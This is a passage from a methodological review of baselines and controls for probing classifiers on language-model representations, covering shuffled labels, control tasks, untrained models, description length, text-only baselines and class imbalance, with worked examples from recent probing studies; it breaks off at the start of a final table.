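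Cao and colleagues interpret a negative score as a sign that the probe has failed to capture the relation's geometry. But a probe that rarely predicts hypernymy can score below the control even if it has learned a lot. Suppose it correctly labels a fifth of the indirect hypernymy pairs, never labels a hyponymy pair as hypernymy, and labels the rest "unrelated". Its F1 is 0.33, while LLaDA's control scored about 0.39. A probe trained only on direct pairs could behave similarly, because distant pairs such as "gym" and "object" occur in less similar contexts. LLaMA's controlled scores do fall with distance and drop below zero at nine links.

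A positive difference is also inconclusive here. ModernBERT's controlled scores were positive, at 0.11 and 0.06, but its raw scores of 0.46 and 0.44 were below the 0.50 that choosing between hypernymy and hyponymy by coin toss would score on both. The coin toss is an unfair comparison because it uses the fact that only two of the seven classes occur in the test, but it shows how much the sign of the difference depends on the choice of baseline.

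Random variation in the control may also explain the smallest negative scores. LLaDA and LLaMA both have 4,096-dimensional vectors, so their random-vector probes should have the same expected score. On indirect hyponymy, these probes scored about 0.38 and 0.42, and rounding accounts for at most half of that difference. LLaDA's score of −0.02 for hypernymy is therefore probably too small to interpret.

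The largest negative difference in these studies is on AmazonCounterfactual in *Beyond Speedup*, where hidden states scored 0.353 and random vectors 0.522. The hidden states can't contain less information about the labels than noise. The classifier may have usually predicted the rarer class, which could produce this accuracy without any signal if that class makes up less than about 35% of the test set. Or it may have learned a pattern in the training data that was misleading on the test data. Balanced accuracy would help distinguish these explanations, since it would be close to 0.5 in the first case and clearly lower in the second.

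## Shuffled labels, control tasks and untrained models as other controls

Replacing the representations with random vectors removes their geometry as well as their information about the property. Other controls change less, either by keeping the real representations and randomising the labels, or by keeping the labels and randomising the network's weights.

### Shuffled labels

For a shuffled-label control, a researcher randomly permutes the training labels, trains the usual probe on the real representations, and scores it against the true test labels. Shuffling breaks the match between vectors and labels but keeps the vectors and the number of training examples in each class the same. If a probe trained on the true labels scores well above this control, neither the class shares nor the fitting procedure can explain the difference.

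Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, used shuffled labels on a three-class task. They gave language models a question with five retrieved documents and probed the models' internal vectors for whether the documents contained one answer, no answer or two conflicting answers. With the true labels, probes scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on the 13 models that had a shuffled-label control. With shuffled labels, they averaged 0.332, with a standard deviation of 0.013. Sampling error alone on 1,435 test examples would produce a standard deviation of about 0.012.

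Each question appears in this dataset three times, once per class, so the majority-class baseline and both kinds of random prediction would also score about a third. Huq and colleagues take the control as evidence that their probe does more than separate arbitrary classes. That reading is a little generous, because any systematic difference between the classes would raise the score on the real labels and leave the control at a third. The conflicting cases include two versions of the same document with different answers, so a probe could be detecting a near-duplicate document, and shuffled labels can't rule that out.

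Shuffled labels are a better test than random vectors when the probe has a penalty on its weights, because overfitting then depends on the geometry of the vectors. If $s_i$ is the variance of the vectors along direction $i$, a ridge probe trained on unrelated labels has scores about as noisy as those of an unpenalised probe with

$$m = \sum_i \left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\tilde\lambda}\right)^2$$

dimensions, where $\tilde\lambda$ is the penalty, slightly increased to allow for the finite sample.

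The earlier example had 3,561 training examples, 768 dimensions, a 70% majority class and a penalty of 0.1. With independent random coordinates of variance 1, $m$ is about 608 and the expected accuracy is 63.3%. If the real representations have the same total variance but 100 directions hold 99% of it, $m$ is about 104, and a probe trained on shuffled labels has an expected accuracy of 69.8%. A probe trained on these representations would therefore beat the random-vector probe by more than six points even if they contained no information about the property.

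Shuffling labels can also help correct for picking the best-scoring layer. Suppose someone tests 32 layers on 1,435 examples with three equally common classes and reports the best score. If the layers were independent, chance alone would raise that score by about 2.6 points. Real layers resemble one another, so the true effect is smaller, and repeating the whole search with shuffled labels would measure it. Huq and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the layer on separate validation examples.

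Shuffling every label before the split can expose code that mistakenly scores a probe on its own training examples, because a flexible probe will memorise the shuffled labels and score well. Shuffling only the training labels hides this error, because the memorised labels no longer match the true labels used for scoring. Neither method detects duplicates that appear in both the training and test sets.

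Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probed five language models for five factors that people consider when assigning blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally. In the larger models, balanced accuracy approached 90% for intention and obligation, while the shuffled-label control stayed near 50%. The researchers weighted the classes equally, so class imbalance could not have raised either score.

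They then added each probe's weight vector, with small adjustments, to a model's hidden state, to see whether the model's judgement of responsibility or blame moved as psychological theory predicts. For comparison, they added a vector of the same length from a shuffled-label probe. Unlike a random-vector probe, which would supply only an arbitrary direction, the shuffled-label probe is fitted to the same hidden states by the same procedure as the real one. At 60% of the models' depth, the real direction passed the tests against the shuffled-label direction, a random direction and leaving the hidden state unchanged in 33 of 50 cases.

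### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe gains by memorising words, which shuffled labels don't show. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang draw one of 45 tags for each word in the vocabulary and give that tag to every occurrence of the word, in both training and test sentences. They draw common tags more often, which keeps the class shares roughly the same as in the real task.

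The highest expected accuracy for a probe on these random tags is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Hewitt and Liang also built a control for predicting which word each word depends on in a parse tree. It randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

They define a probe's selectivity as

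$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Their main results are for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, which are networks that read a sentence one word at a time:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
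| Part of speech | Far fewer hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large one adds 0.1 points on the real part-of-speech task and 21.6 on its control task. Hewitt and Liang concluded that researchers commonly use far larger probes than they need. Shrinking the hidden layer, training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights could all improve selectivity on parts of speech with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to limit probe complexity at the time, did not do this consistently.

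Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised words. The linear and large probes have selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5 but are almost equally accurate on the same vectors, so selectivity can't measure how much information about parts of speech those vectors contain. There is some evidence that the two probes work differently. The large probe often mislabelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate cues for plurals and proper nouns.

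Selectivity also depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the representation. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy was 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first layer, but its selectivity rose to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang attribute this rise to probes relying less on word identity, because it is harder to read from the second layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection, that a control-task score does not come solely from the probe. The paper uses this to explain two conflicting results. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper pointed the other way. Hewitt and Liang's results support the objection, since the same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with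 the first layer and 65.2% with the second.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The best possible model for the control just memorises each word's tag and predicts the most common tag for words it has not seen.

Control tasks are still used despite these objections. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original construction, which gives each distinct word in a part-of-speech dataset a random tag. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, but describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. If each input gets its own random label, nothing that a probe memorises carries over to the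 test set, so the control score stays at its no-signal level however flexible the probe is. High selectivity then can't be used to judge whether the probe is memorising.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to a different shortcut. It probes hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict which ones succeed when patched (copied) into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position.

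One of its controls gives all states at the same position the same random label, and measures how well a probe can read position. Another shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. This is better evidence than a comparison with an ordinary shuffle, which would also have destroyed the link between position and success.

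### Untrained models

Comparing a network with an untrained copy shows how much of a probe's score depends on what the network learned in training.

Zhang and Bowman compared untrained LSTMs with LSTMs trained on four objectives, including translation and language modelling. Besides parts of speech, they probed for supertags, which are detailed grammatical categories that describe how a word combines with those around it. Their data contained 1,327 supertags. They also calculated a word baseline, which gives each word its most common tag in the training data. The table shows supertag accuracy for the best untrained and best trained networks:

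| Labelled data used | Word baseline | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the labelled data, the untrained network scores less than eight points below the trained one and almost 14 above the word baseline, which itself uses much more information than class frequencies. On part-of-speech tagging, the word baseline scores 89.9, the untrained network 93.8 and the trained network 97.0. With 1% of the data, those scores fall to 81.8, 79.5 and 94.8, respectively.

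A probe on an untrained network beats baselines based on class frequencies because the network preserves word identity and context. A probe on the embedding layer alone scored 71.6% on supertags, the same as the word baseline. Zhang and Bowman attributed the gain beyond that score to neighbouring words, whose combinations a probe can memorise if it has enough labelled examples. With 1% of the data, the probe encounters too few combinations to do this well.

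Zhang and Bowman checked this explanation by training probes to identify nearby words from a hidden state. The untrained networks did better than all the trained ones, so the trained networks' advantage on tags can't come from storing the exact neighbouring words more faithfully.

Hewitt and Liang's results show why it helps to combine controls. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on the output of an untrained LSTM run on top of ELMo's word embeddings, and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. The two differed much more in selectivity, which was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. Probes on the trained layer did as well with less access to word identity, whereas the accuracies alone might suggest that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

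Untrained models can also score well outside language. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested models pretrained on EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One of them, REVE, was pretrained on more than 60,000 hours of recordings. It had a macro-averaged AUROC of 0.570 in distinguishing normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia, while an untrained copy had 0.667. On seizure detection, the pretrained model scored higher, with 0.793 against 0.691. Both untrained scores are well above the no-signal score of 0.5, so a pretrained model's score above 0.5 would not show that pretraining helped.

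### Random projections

Yu and colleagues also multiplied each hidden state by a random matrix that compressed it to 64 numbers, using the same matrix for training and test examples. Probes on the full hidden states generally did better than probes on these projections. Yu and colleagues point out that the projections retain part of the original signal, so they serve as a compressed representation for comparison rather than a chance baseline.

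A random projection of this kind roughly preserves the distances between vectors. With 64 dimensions, squared distances typically change by about 18%, so examples that were close together tend to stay close. If the classes differ along a few directions that hold most of the variance, a linear probe on the projected vectors can do almost as well as the original. Accuracy falls much further if the variation within each class is equal in every direction. In that case, projecting from 4,096 dimensions to 64 keeps, on average, a sixty-fourth of the squared separation between the classes, which would lower a balanced accuracy of 90% to about 56%.

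### Description length as an alternative to accuracy

Probing accuracy often differs by only a few points between a real task and a control task, or between a trained and an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman widened the gap by training the probe on less data, and Hewitt and Liang widened it by using a smaller probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a score that captures both effects.

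Imagine that a sender has the representations and the labels, while a receiver has only the representations. A probe's probabilities can serve as a code in which the label $y$ of an example $x$ costs $-\log_2 p(y \mid x)$ bits, but the receiver also needs the probe. Voita and Titov's online code solves this by having both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far. If the $K$ classes are labelled in blocks ending at examples $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, the total length is

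$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

The sender transmits the first block, 0.1% of the dataset, with a code that treats all classes as equally likely. The sender and receiver each train a probe with weights $\theta_1$ on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. Both then retrain on all the data sent so far, which roughly doubles at each step. A probe that needs few examples to learn the task gives a short code. In a second method, the variational code, the sender also transmits the probe's weights, so simple probes give shorter codes. The two methods produced closely matching results.

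With a large probe on ELMo's word embeddings, accuracy was 93.7% for parts of speech and 96.3% for the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task. Accuracy is higher on the control task because its tags depend only on the word, while real parts of speech also depend on context, which these embeddings lack. The code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length also showed a clearer difference between trained and untrained networks. On another part-of-speech dataset, the trained network had an accuracy of 97.8% and a code length of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for the untrained one.

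Voita and Titov also report compression, the length of a uniform code divided by the length of the probe's code. Class imbalance affects this ratio. For the narrative dataset with a 70.1% majority class, knowing the class shares alone gives a compression of about 1.9. Researchers can remove this advantage by using the label entropy as the reference. Description length still needs a control, because it changes how researchers score a probe without changing what the probe can learn from its input.

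### Whether any baseline is enough

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argued that none of the baselines in use could show that a representation encodes linguistic structure. They first tested how well probes could identify a word's neighbours from its BERT vector. Choosing among 8,282 words, the probes identified the next word 62% of the time and the previous word 51%. With vectors from BERT's embedding layer, which has no access to context, the probes identified neighbouring words at most 12% of the time.

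Kunz and Kuhlmann reasoned that a probe with this much information might learn a grammatical task from scratch, even if the vectors did not encode grammar. Under this hypothesis, which they called the context-only hypothesis, the probe uses only the identities of neighbouring words. They argued that researchers who claim to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that no existing baseline let them do so.

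Control tasks and fixed random word vectors test only how well a probe memorises words. A network's embedding layer contains no information about neighbouring words, so a contextual representation could beat it simply by including that information. Untrained networks also include it, which makes them a stronger baseline, but a trained network might beat them only because it stores the context in a form the probe can use more easily. A decisive baseline would match the trained representation in everything except linguistic structure, and Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that anyone can construct one without fully understanding the network.

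They also doubted that restricting the probe solves the problem. With 512 or fewer training examples, probes for whether one word depends on another were more accurate on BERT's embedding layer than on its sixth layer, but with more data the sixth layer gave better results. For ELMo, repeating each word embedding to double its length made probes on the embeddings more accurate than probes on the first contextual layer, up to about 2,000 examples. The repetition added no information, and it hardly changed the embeddings' accuracy when the probes were trained on all the data. Comparisons on small datasets therefore need representations of equal size.

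Kunz and Kuhlmann are right about the strong claim. A sentence's grammar depends largely on its words and their order, so a vector that identified every word and its position would contain enough information to determine any label a parser could assign. A high score would then not show whether the network had stored the structure or the probe had computed it.

Many probing claims are weaker than this, and a control can support them by ruling out one specific explanation. Zhang and Bowman's test of neighbouring words is an example. It does not rule out that training gives similar vectors to words with similar uses, but that would still mean training had added something useful for grammar.

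Zare takes this more limited approach and says each control narrows one interpretation without ruling out all confounding. No task met all four of the study's conditions for crediting a result to pretraining. In another result, probes could tell which of two datasets an EEG recording came from with an AUROC of 1.000, and shuffling the labels reduced this to about 0.5. This control showed that the probes had found a real difference but couldn't identify its source, which could have been the equipment, the patients or the way researchers had processed the recordings.

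The table compares the controls, assuming that the random-vector probe gets a new vector for every example:

| Control | Keeps | Destroys | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-class baseline | The most common training label | All use of the input | Always predicting one class |
| Random-vector probe | Labels, probe and number of dimensions | Information about the input and the real geometry | Learning class shares from uninformative input |
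| Shuffled labels | Real vectors and class counts | The match between vectors and labels | Class shares and the fitting procedure |
| Control task | Real vectors and one label per word | The link between labels and grammar | Memorising words, if the control score is low |
| Untrained model | Architecture, word identity and some context | What the network learned in training | Information available without training |
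| Random projection | Part of the real signal | Detail lost in compression | None of these; it shows how well the signal survives compression |

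## Published probe results compared with class frequencies

When a paper reports its label counts, readers can calculate the score that class frequencies alone would give. Several results from 2026 look quite different after this comparison, and some look better.

### Unsafe tool calls

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied language models that can call software tools, for example to filter a list of job applicants. They wanted to know at which layer an upcoming unsafe call is easiest to predict, so that they could intervene there. They trained a logistic probe at each layer on the vector for the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe had to predict whether the response would include a tool call that carries out a harmful request. For each model, they chose the layer with the highest balanced accuracy on 2,560 validation responses:

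| Model | Unsafe responses | Safe responses | Probe accuracy | Majority-class baseline | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2,558 | 93.83% | 99.92% | 96.91% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 318 | 2,241 | 83.21% | 87.57% | 85.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,715 | 826 | 73.39% | 67.49% | 73.66% |

Llama's probe has the highest accuracy relative to the majority-class baseline, and Qwen's has the lowest. Their order reverses under balanced accuracy.

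A probe can pick up information about the class and still be less accurate than a baseline that always predicts the common class. The two give different answers only when the probe predicts the rare class, so the probe beats the baseline only if more than half of those predictions are right.

Ministral's scores imply that its probe caught about 280 of the 318 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 390 safe ones. Only 42% of the flags were right, which is why the probe's accuracy is 4.4 points below the baseline. Still, a flagged response was more than three times as likely to be unsafe as an average one, since 12% of all responses were unsafe.

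The training method made this outcome likely. Bonás and colleagues weighted the two classes equally. A probe trained this way tends to flag a response when it seems more likely to be unsafe than the average training response, even if it is probably safe. This raises balanced accuracy but lowers ordinary accuracy when unsafe responses are rare.

Qwen's balanced accuracy of 96.91% is the highest of the three, but it depends on only two unsafe responses. The probe must have caught both, because its balanced accuracy could not have exceeded 75% if it had caught only one. Its scores imply 158 false alarms, so it flagged 160 responses.

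The 160 flagged responses are all the answers to five prompts. The validation set had 80 prompts (16 scenarios in five languages), and the model answered each one 32 times. The probe's only input is the prompt's vector, so it makes the same prediction for all 32 answers. If both unsafe responses came from the same prompt, a probe that flagged five of the 80 prompts at random would include that prompt one time in 16. This makes the result weak evidence, especially for the best of 32 layers.

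Bonás and colleagues report that both unsafe responses came from one of the 11 families of related scenarios. When they resampled the families to estimate uncertainty, 3,491 of 10,000 resamples contained no unsafe response, so balanced accuracy was undefined for those. That is close to the 35% expected when a single family holds all the unsafe responses. They say that even a narrow interval from the remaining resamples is limited evidence that they chose the right layer.

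Accuracy would not have been a useful measure for Qwen either. No prompt led to more than two unsafe answers out of 32, so flagging any prompt as unsafe would add at least 30 errors and remove at most two. No probe on these vectors could therefore have exceeded the accuracy of the majority-class baseline. This problem can arise whenever researchers probe for a rare behaviour that varies between repeated answers to the same prompt.

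Ministral's result has more support, but its 318 unsafe responses also come from at most 80 prompts, so they provide far less evidence than 318 independent examples would.

### Text-only baselines

Comparison with the majority-class baseline makes *PRISM*'s probes look worse than they are, and makes the probes in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* look better than they are. The probes in the second paper easily beat the majority-class baseline, but they often beat a classifier that does not use the model's vectors by much less, or not at all.

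The study introduces ConfabQA, a set of 784 factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema, and tests the language model Qwen3-1.7B on it. The questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the model's training data ends. The model answered 235 correctly, refused to answer 147 and got 402 wrong. The probes use the vector for the last prompt token, compressed to 16 dimensions, and their scores are averages over five-fold cross-validation.

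For comparison, the study trains four classifiers without the model's vectors. One uses the words and word pairs in the question. Another uses simple features such as its length and whether it mentions a year. The other two add the question's subject, and then its subject and its category (well-known, obscure or recent). The table gives the best of the four for each task, leaving out the category when it would give away the answer:

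| What the probe predicts | Majority class | Best text-only baseline | Probe | Gain over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 |
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 2.4 |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure facts only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Whether the question is about a later event | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 3.0 |

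The last row shows most clearly why beating the majority class is not enough. The probe beats it by 36 points, but nearly every question about a later event names a year, so a classifier that checks for a year does almost as well. The probe's score shows that the vector preserves information about the question, which is expected because the vector is computed from the question.

Predicting correctness has a similar problem. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 62% of the well-known facts, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of the recent ones. Predicting "correct" for every well-known fact and "incorrect" for everything else would be right 74.5% of the time, 4.5 points more than always predicting the majority class. A probe could do the same by detecting how famous or recent the subject is, without detecting whether the model's answer is correct.

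The 2.4-point gain on correctness is smaller than the standard deviation between folds, which was 3.1 points. The comparison is strict, though, because the baseline uses a category assigned by a human annotator. Without that category, the best baseline scores 77.9% and the gain is 4.5 points. In 30 random samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the average gain over the strongest baseline was 4.3 points. Among questions about events before the cutoff, the average gain was only 1.3 points, and some samples showed a loss. The vectors may carry a little extra information about correctness, but far less than the 12-point margin over the majority class suggests.

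The evidence on refusals is stronger. The 7.4-point gain is about four times the standard deviation between folds. The probe correctly identified 122 of the 147 refusals and misclassified 33 of the 402 wrong answers as refusals, so 79% of its refusal predictions were correct.

Balanced metrics cannot replace a text-only baseline. All of the refusals and 246 of the 402 wrong answers were responses to questions about later events. A rule that predicts a refusal for every such question would have a balanced accuracy of 69% and an AUROC of 0.69. The probe scored much higher, at 87% and 0.944, but part of its margin over chance (50% and 0.5) could come from detecting whether a question is about a later event.

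Comparisons between models change too. On refusals against wrong answers, Llama 3.2 3B's probe has the highest accuracy and Gemma 2 2B's the lowest, but their gains over the text are in the opposite order:

| Model | Majority class | Best text-only baseline | Probe | Gain over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.6% | 67.6% | 83.9% | 16.3 |

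Llama refused almost every question about later events that it could not answer, so its refusals were easy to predict from the question. Its small gain is weak evidence of how clearly its vectors represent refusal, because predictions from the question text alone were already within 6.4 points of the maximum score.

Text-only baselines don't always explain most of a probe's score. On balanced samples from PopQA, another set of factual questions, Llama's correctness probe beat the strongest text-only baseline by 24.9 points, while Qwen3-1.7B's led by 4.4. Without the questions Llama had refused, its probe scored 82.4% and the best baseline scored 61.6%, still a margin of 20.8 points.

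The model computes the vector from the prompt alone, so in principle the vector cannot contain any information about the label that the prompt lacks. Even a large gain over the text baseline shows only that the model has made some information easy to extract that a simple text classifier could not learn from a few hundred questions. A stronger text classifier might close part of the gap, and the study calls its baseline a likely lower bound.

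### AUROC and equal class sizes

The three common remedies for class imbalance are to report a metric such as AUROC, to discard examples until the classes are equal in size, and to weight the classes during training. None of them corrects for cues in the text.

Mendi and Bent made AUROC their main probe metric because the assistant needed to speak at few moments in their group conversations. They point out that raw accuracy can understate what a representation contains, as it did for *PRISM*. Before Qwen3-8B began to reason, a probe for its coming decision had an AUROC of 0.664, with a standard deviation of 0.034, while a classifier using only the conversation's text scored 0.631. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. Compared with the text-only baseline, the probe found little sign of a decision before the model reasoned, although comparing its score only with 0.5 would suggest that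 the model had partly decided in advance.

Another probe predicted which of five kinds of help the conversation needed. Balanced accuracy should be 0.20 without a signal, but probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29. The real probe scored 0.506 before the reasoning and 0.335 after it. The later score is 13.5 points above 0.20 but less than five points above the shuffled-label result. With roughly 40 examples of each kind, the shuffled-label result is a safer baseline than the theoretical 0.20.

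AUROC would also help with a puzzling result in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. A correctness probe trained on Gemma's ConfabQA answers had an accuracy of only 38.3% on PopQA, where the majority class made up 80.2% of answers. The study describes this as a collapse. If most of Gemma's PopQA answers were incorrect, at least 42% of all the answers must have been incorrect ones that the probe labeled correct. Accuracy doesn't show whether the probe's ranking of answers was useless on the new questions or the ranking was still good and the cutoff was badly placed.

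In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had language models write references from memory and checked each author list, title, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got only 13 to 16% of author lists right, depending on how many references they requested at once. Always predicting "wrong" would be right about 86% of the time for authors, but less than half the time for DOIs. Chen and colleagues instead trained and tested their probes on equal numbers of correct and wrong fields, so the majority-class baseline is 50% for every field.

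Chen and colleagues generated about 12,000 references per model, and Qwen's accuracy implies that about 1,650 of its references had the right authors. Balancing the classes by pairing these with an equal number of wrong ones would leave about 3,300 references and discard more than 70%. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they downsampled for a later set of classifiers, which used individual neurons. The probes didn't need equal classes in the test set for a fair no-signal score, since their results are reported as AUROC.

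Probes on the best layers had AUROCs of 0.935 for authors, 0.888 for titles and 0.830 for years, which class frequencies cannot explain. But the probes' inputs were the vectors of the generated words. The score for years was highest at layer 2 of 64 and declined in later layers, which suggests that much of the signal may come from which year the model wrote. A classifier trained on the text of each field would test this.

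Probes trained on one field had AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field differently. That may be right, but the probes would also fail to transfer if they had mainly learned cues in the text, such as recent years or unusual surnames.

### Class weighting

Class weighting keeps all the data, but it has had mixed results.

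Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether Llama Guard, a safety classifier, would label a model's answer unsafe. To try to prevent class imbalance, they had one model answer every candidate prompt, then sampled prompts with the aim of making 40% of the answers unsafe. But unsafe answers were still rare in most cases when the six models in the experiment answered these prompts. They then tested class weighting, which did not consistently improve the probes.

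This result is less surprising because their main metric was AUROC. In logistic regression, weighting the classes mostly shifts the intercept, which adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change the ranking that AUROC measures. *CaresAI at CT-DEB26* (2026) used text embeddings to predict dosing errors in clinical trials. Its logistic regression showed this pattern, with an AUROC between 0.791 and 0.798 under every weighting. A neural network on the same task improved from 0.806 without weights to 0.838 with them, perhaps because weighting changed which features it learned.

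Class weighting can also lower a probe's scores. *Per-Aetiology Contrastive Severity Embeddings with Phonological Pseudo-Labelling for Multilingual Dysarthric Speech* (2026) used probes to grade how severely a disease had impaired a person's speech. For ALS, the training set had 1,501 mild, 207 moderate and 231 severe samples. With balanced weights, the probe labelled most moderate samples as severe, and its F1 for the moderate class was 0.038. Removing the weights raised that score to 0.589 and macro-F1 from 0.586 to 0.788.

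The paper's explanation is that the moderate and severe classes are too similar for the weighted probe to separate. This seems incomplete, because weighting multiplied the weight of errors on both classes by nearly the same factor, about seven, and so should have had little effect on the choice between them. Overfitting may have contributed, since larger weights make a probe fit the few examples of rare classes more closely, despite the penalty on its coefficients.

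The same weights can therefore leave AUROC unchanged, raise balanced accuracy and lower macro-F1. A weighted probe's macro-F1 or accuracy may depend more on where its cutoff fell than on the representation. A poor score from a weighted probe is a reason to try an unweighted one before concluding that the vectors lack the information.

### Training with a handful of positive examples

Balancing the classes by discarding common examples loses the most data when the rare class has only a few examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tested whether this balancing is worthwhile. The paper considers a developer who wants to detect dangerous behaviour in a model and has thousands of harmless examples but very few of the behaviour.

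The two tasks were to detect spam emails from the vectors of Gemma-2-9b and dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers trained several kinds of probe on small numbers of positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). Linear probes and probes on sparse features used a weighted loss, so for these the experiment compares class weighting on all the data with discarding negatives until the classes are equal.

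Besides AUROC, they measured recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is the share of positives the probe catches when the cutoff is set so that it flags only 1% of negatives. A probe with no signal would catch 1% of positives, whatever the class sizes. The measure matters for monitoring because a probe can have a high AUROC and still be unusable if it catches most positives only after flagging a tenth of normal traffic.

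The table shows how much the scores changed, on average, when the five best kinds of probe had all the negatives instead of an equal number:

| Test data | Positive training examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
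| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives help because a linear probe depends heavily on the difference between the average positive vector and the average negative one. With five examples of each, both averages are noisy. Using 1,750 negatives almost eliminates the noise in the negative average, which halves the variance of the difference if the two classes vary equally. With 100 positives, the extra negatives also nearly halve the variance, but it is already small, so the scores improve less.

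The probes had trained only on emails, and the benefit did not carry over reliably to text messages. Recall at 1% fell in both ranges, even when AUROC rose slightly.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam examples based on the real ones. For the five best kinds of probe, doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number of positives tenfold or twentyfold with synthetic examples made performance worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the synthetic emails.

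The word "Reliable" in the title is somewhat too strong. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for current models, and they kept only the emails that the model already classified correctly when asked. Their test sets also had classes of equal size. This doesn't affect AUROC or recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but it obscures how many alarms would be false in practice. If one message in 1,000 were positive, a probe with 50% recall at a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 20 false alarms for every correct one.

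### How common inflated scores are

These cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often class frequencies inflate published probe scores. Readers can check *PRISM* because Bonás and colleagues reported the label counts and the majority-class baseline beside their scores, and researchers who do that may also be more careful in other ways. Readers can't check a paper that gives only an accuracy, with no class shares.

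*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* states that the probing literature usually omits text-only baselines, but gives no count to support this. It recommends re-evaluating correctness probes with accuracies of 80 to 90% against such a baseline. The outcome is hard to predict, since in the paper's own results the same method produced a gain of 25 points for Llama on PopQA and a loss of 2.5 points for Qwen on obscure facts.

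Estimating how often probing papers report inflated scores or omit baselines would require taking a random sample of them and recording each paper's metric, test-set class shares and any baselines. Inflated scores and missing baselines would need separate counts, because a paper with equal classes can harmlessly omit the majority-class baseline, and a paper that includes it may still have a probe that learned nothing beyond the text.

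## Choosing a baseline and reporting the comparison

The baseline that a probing result needs depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
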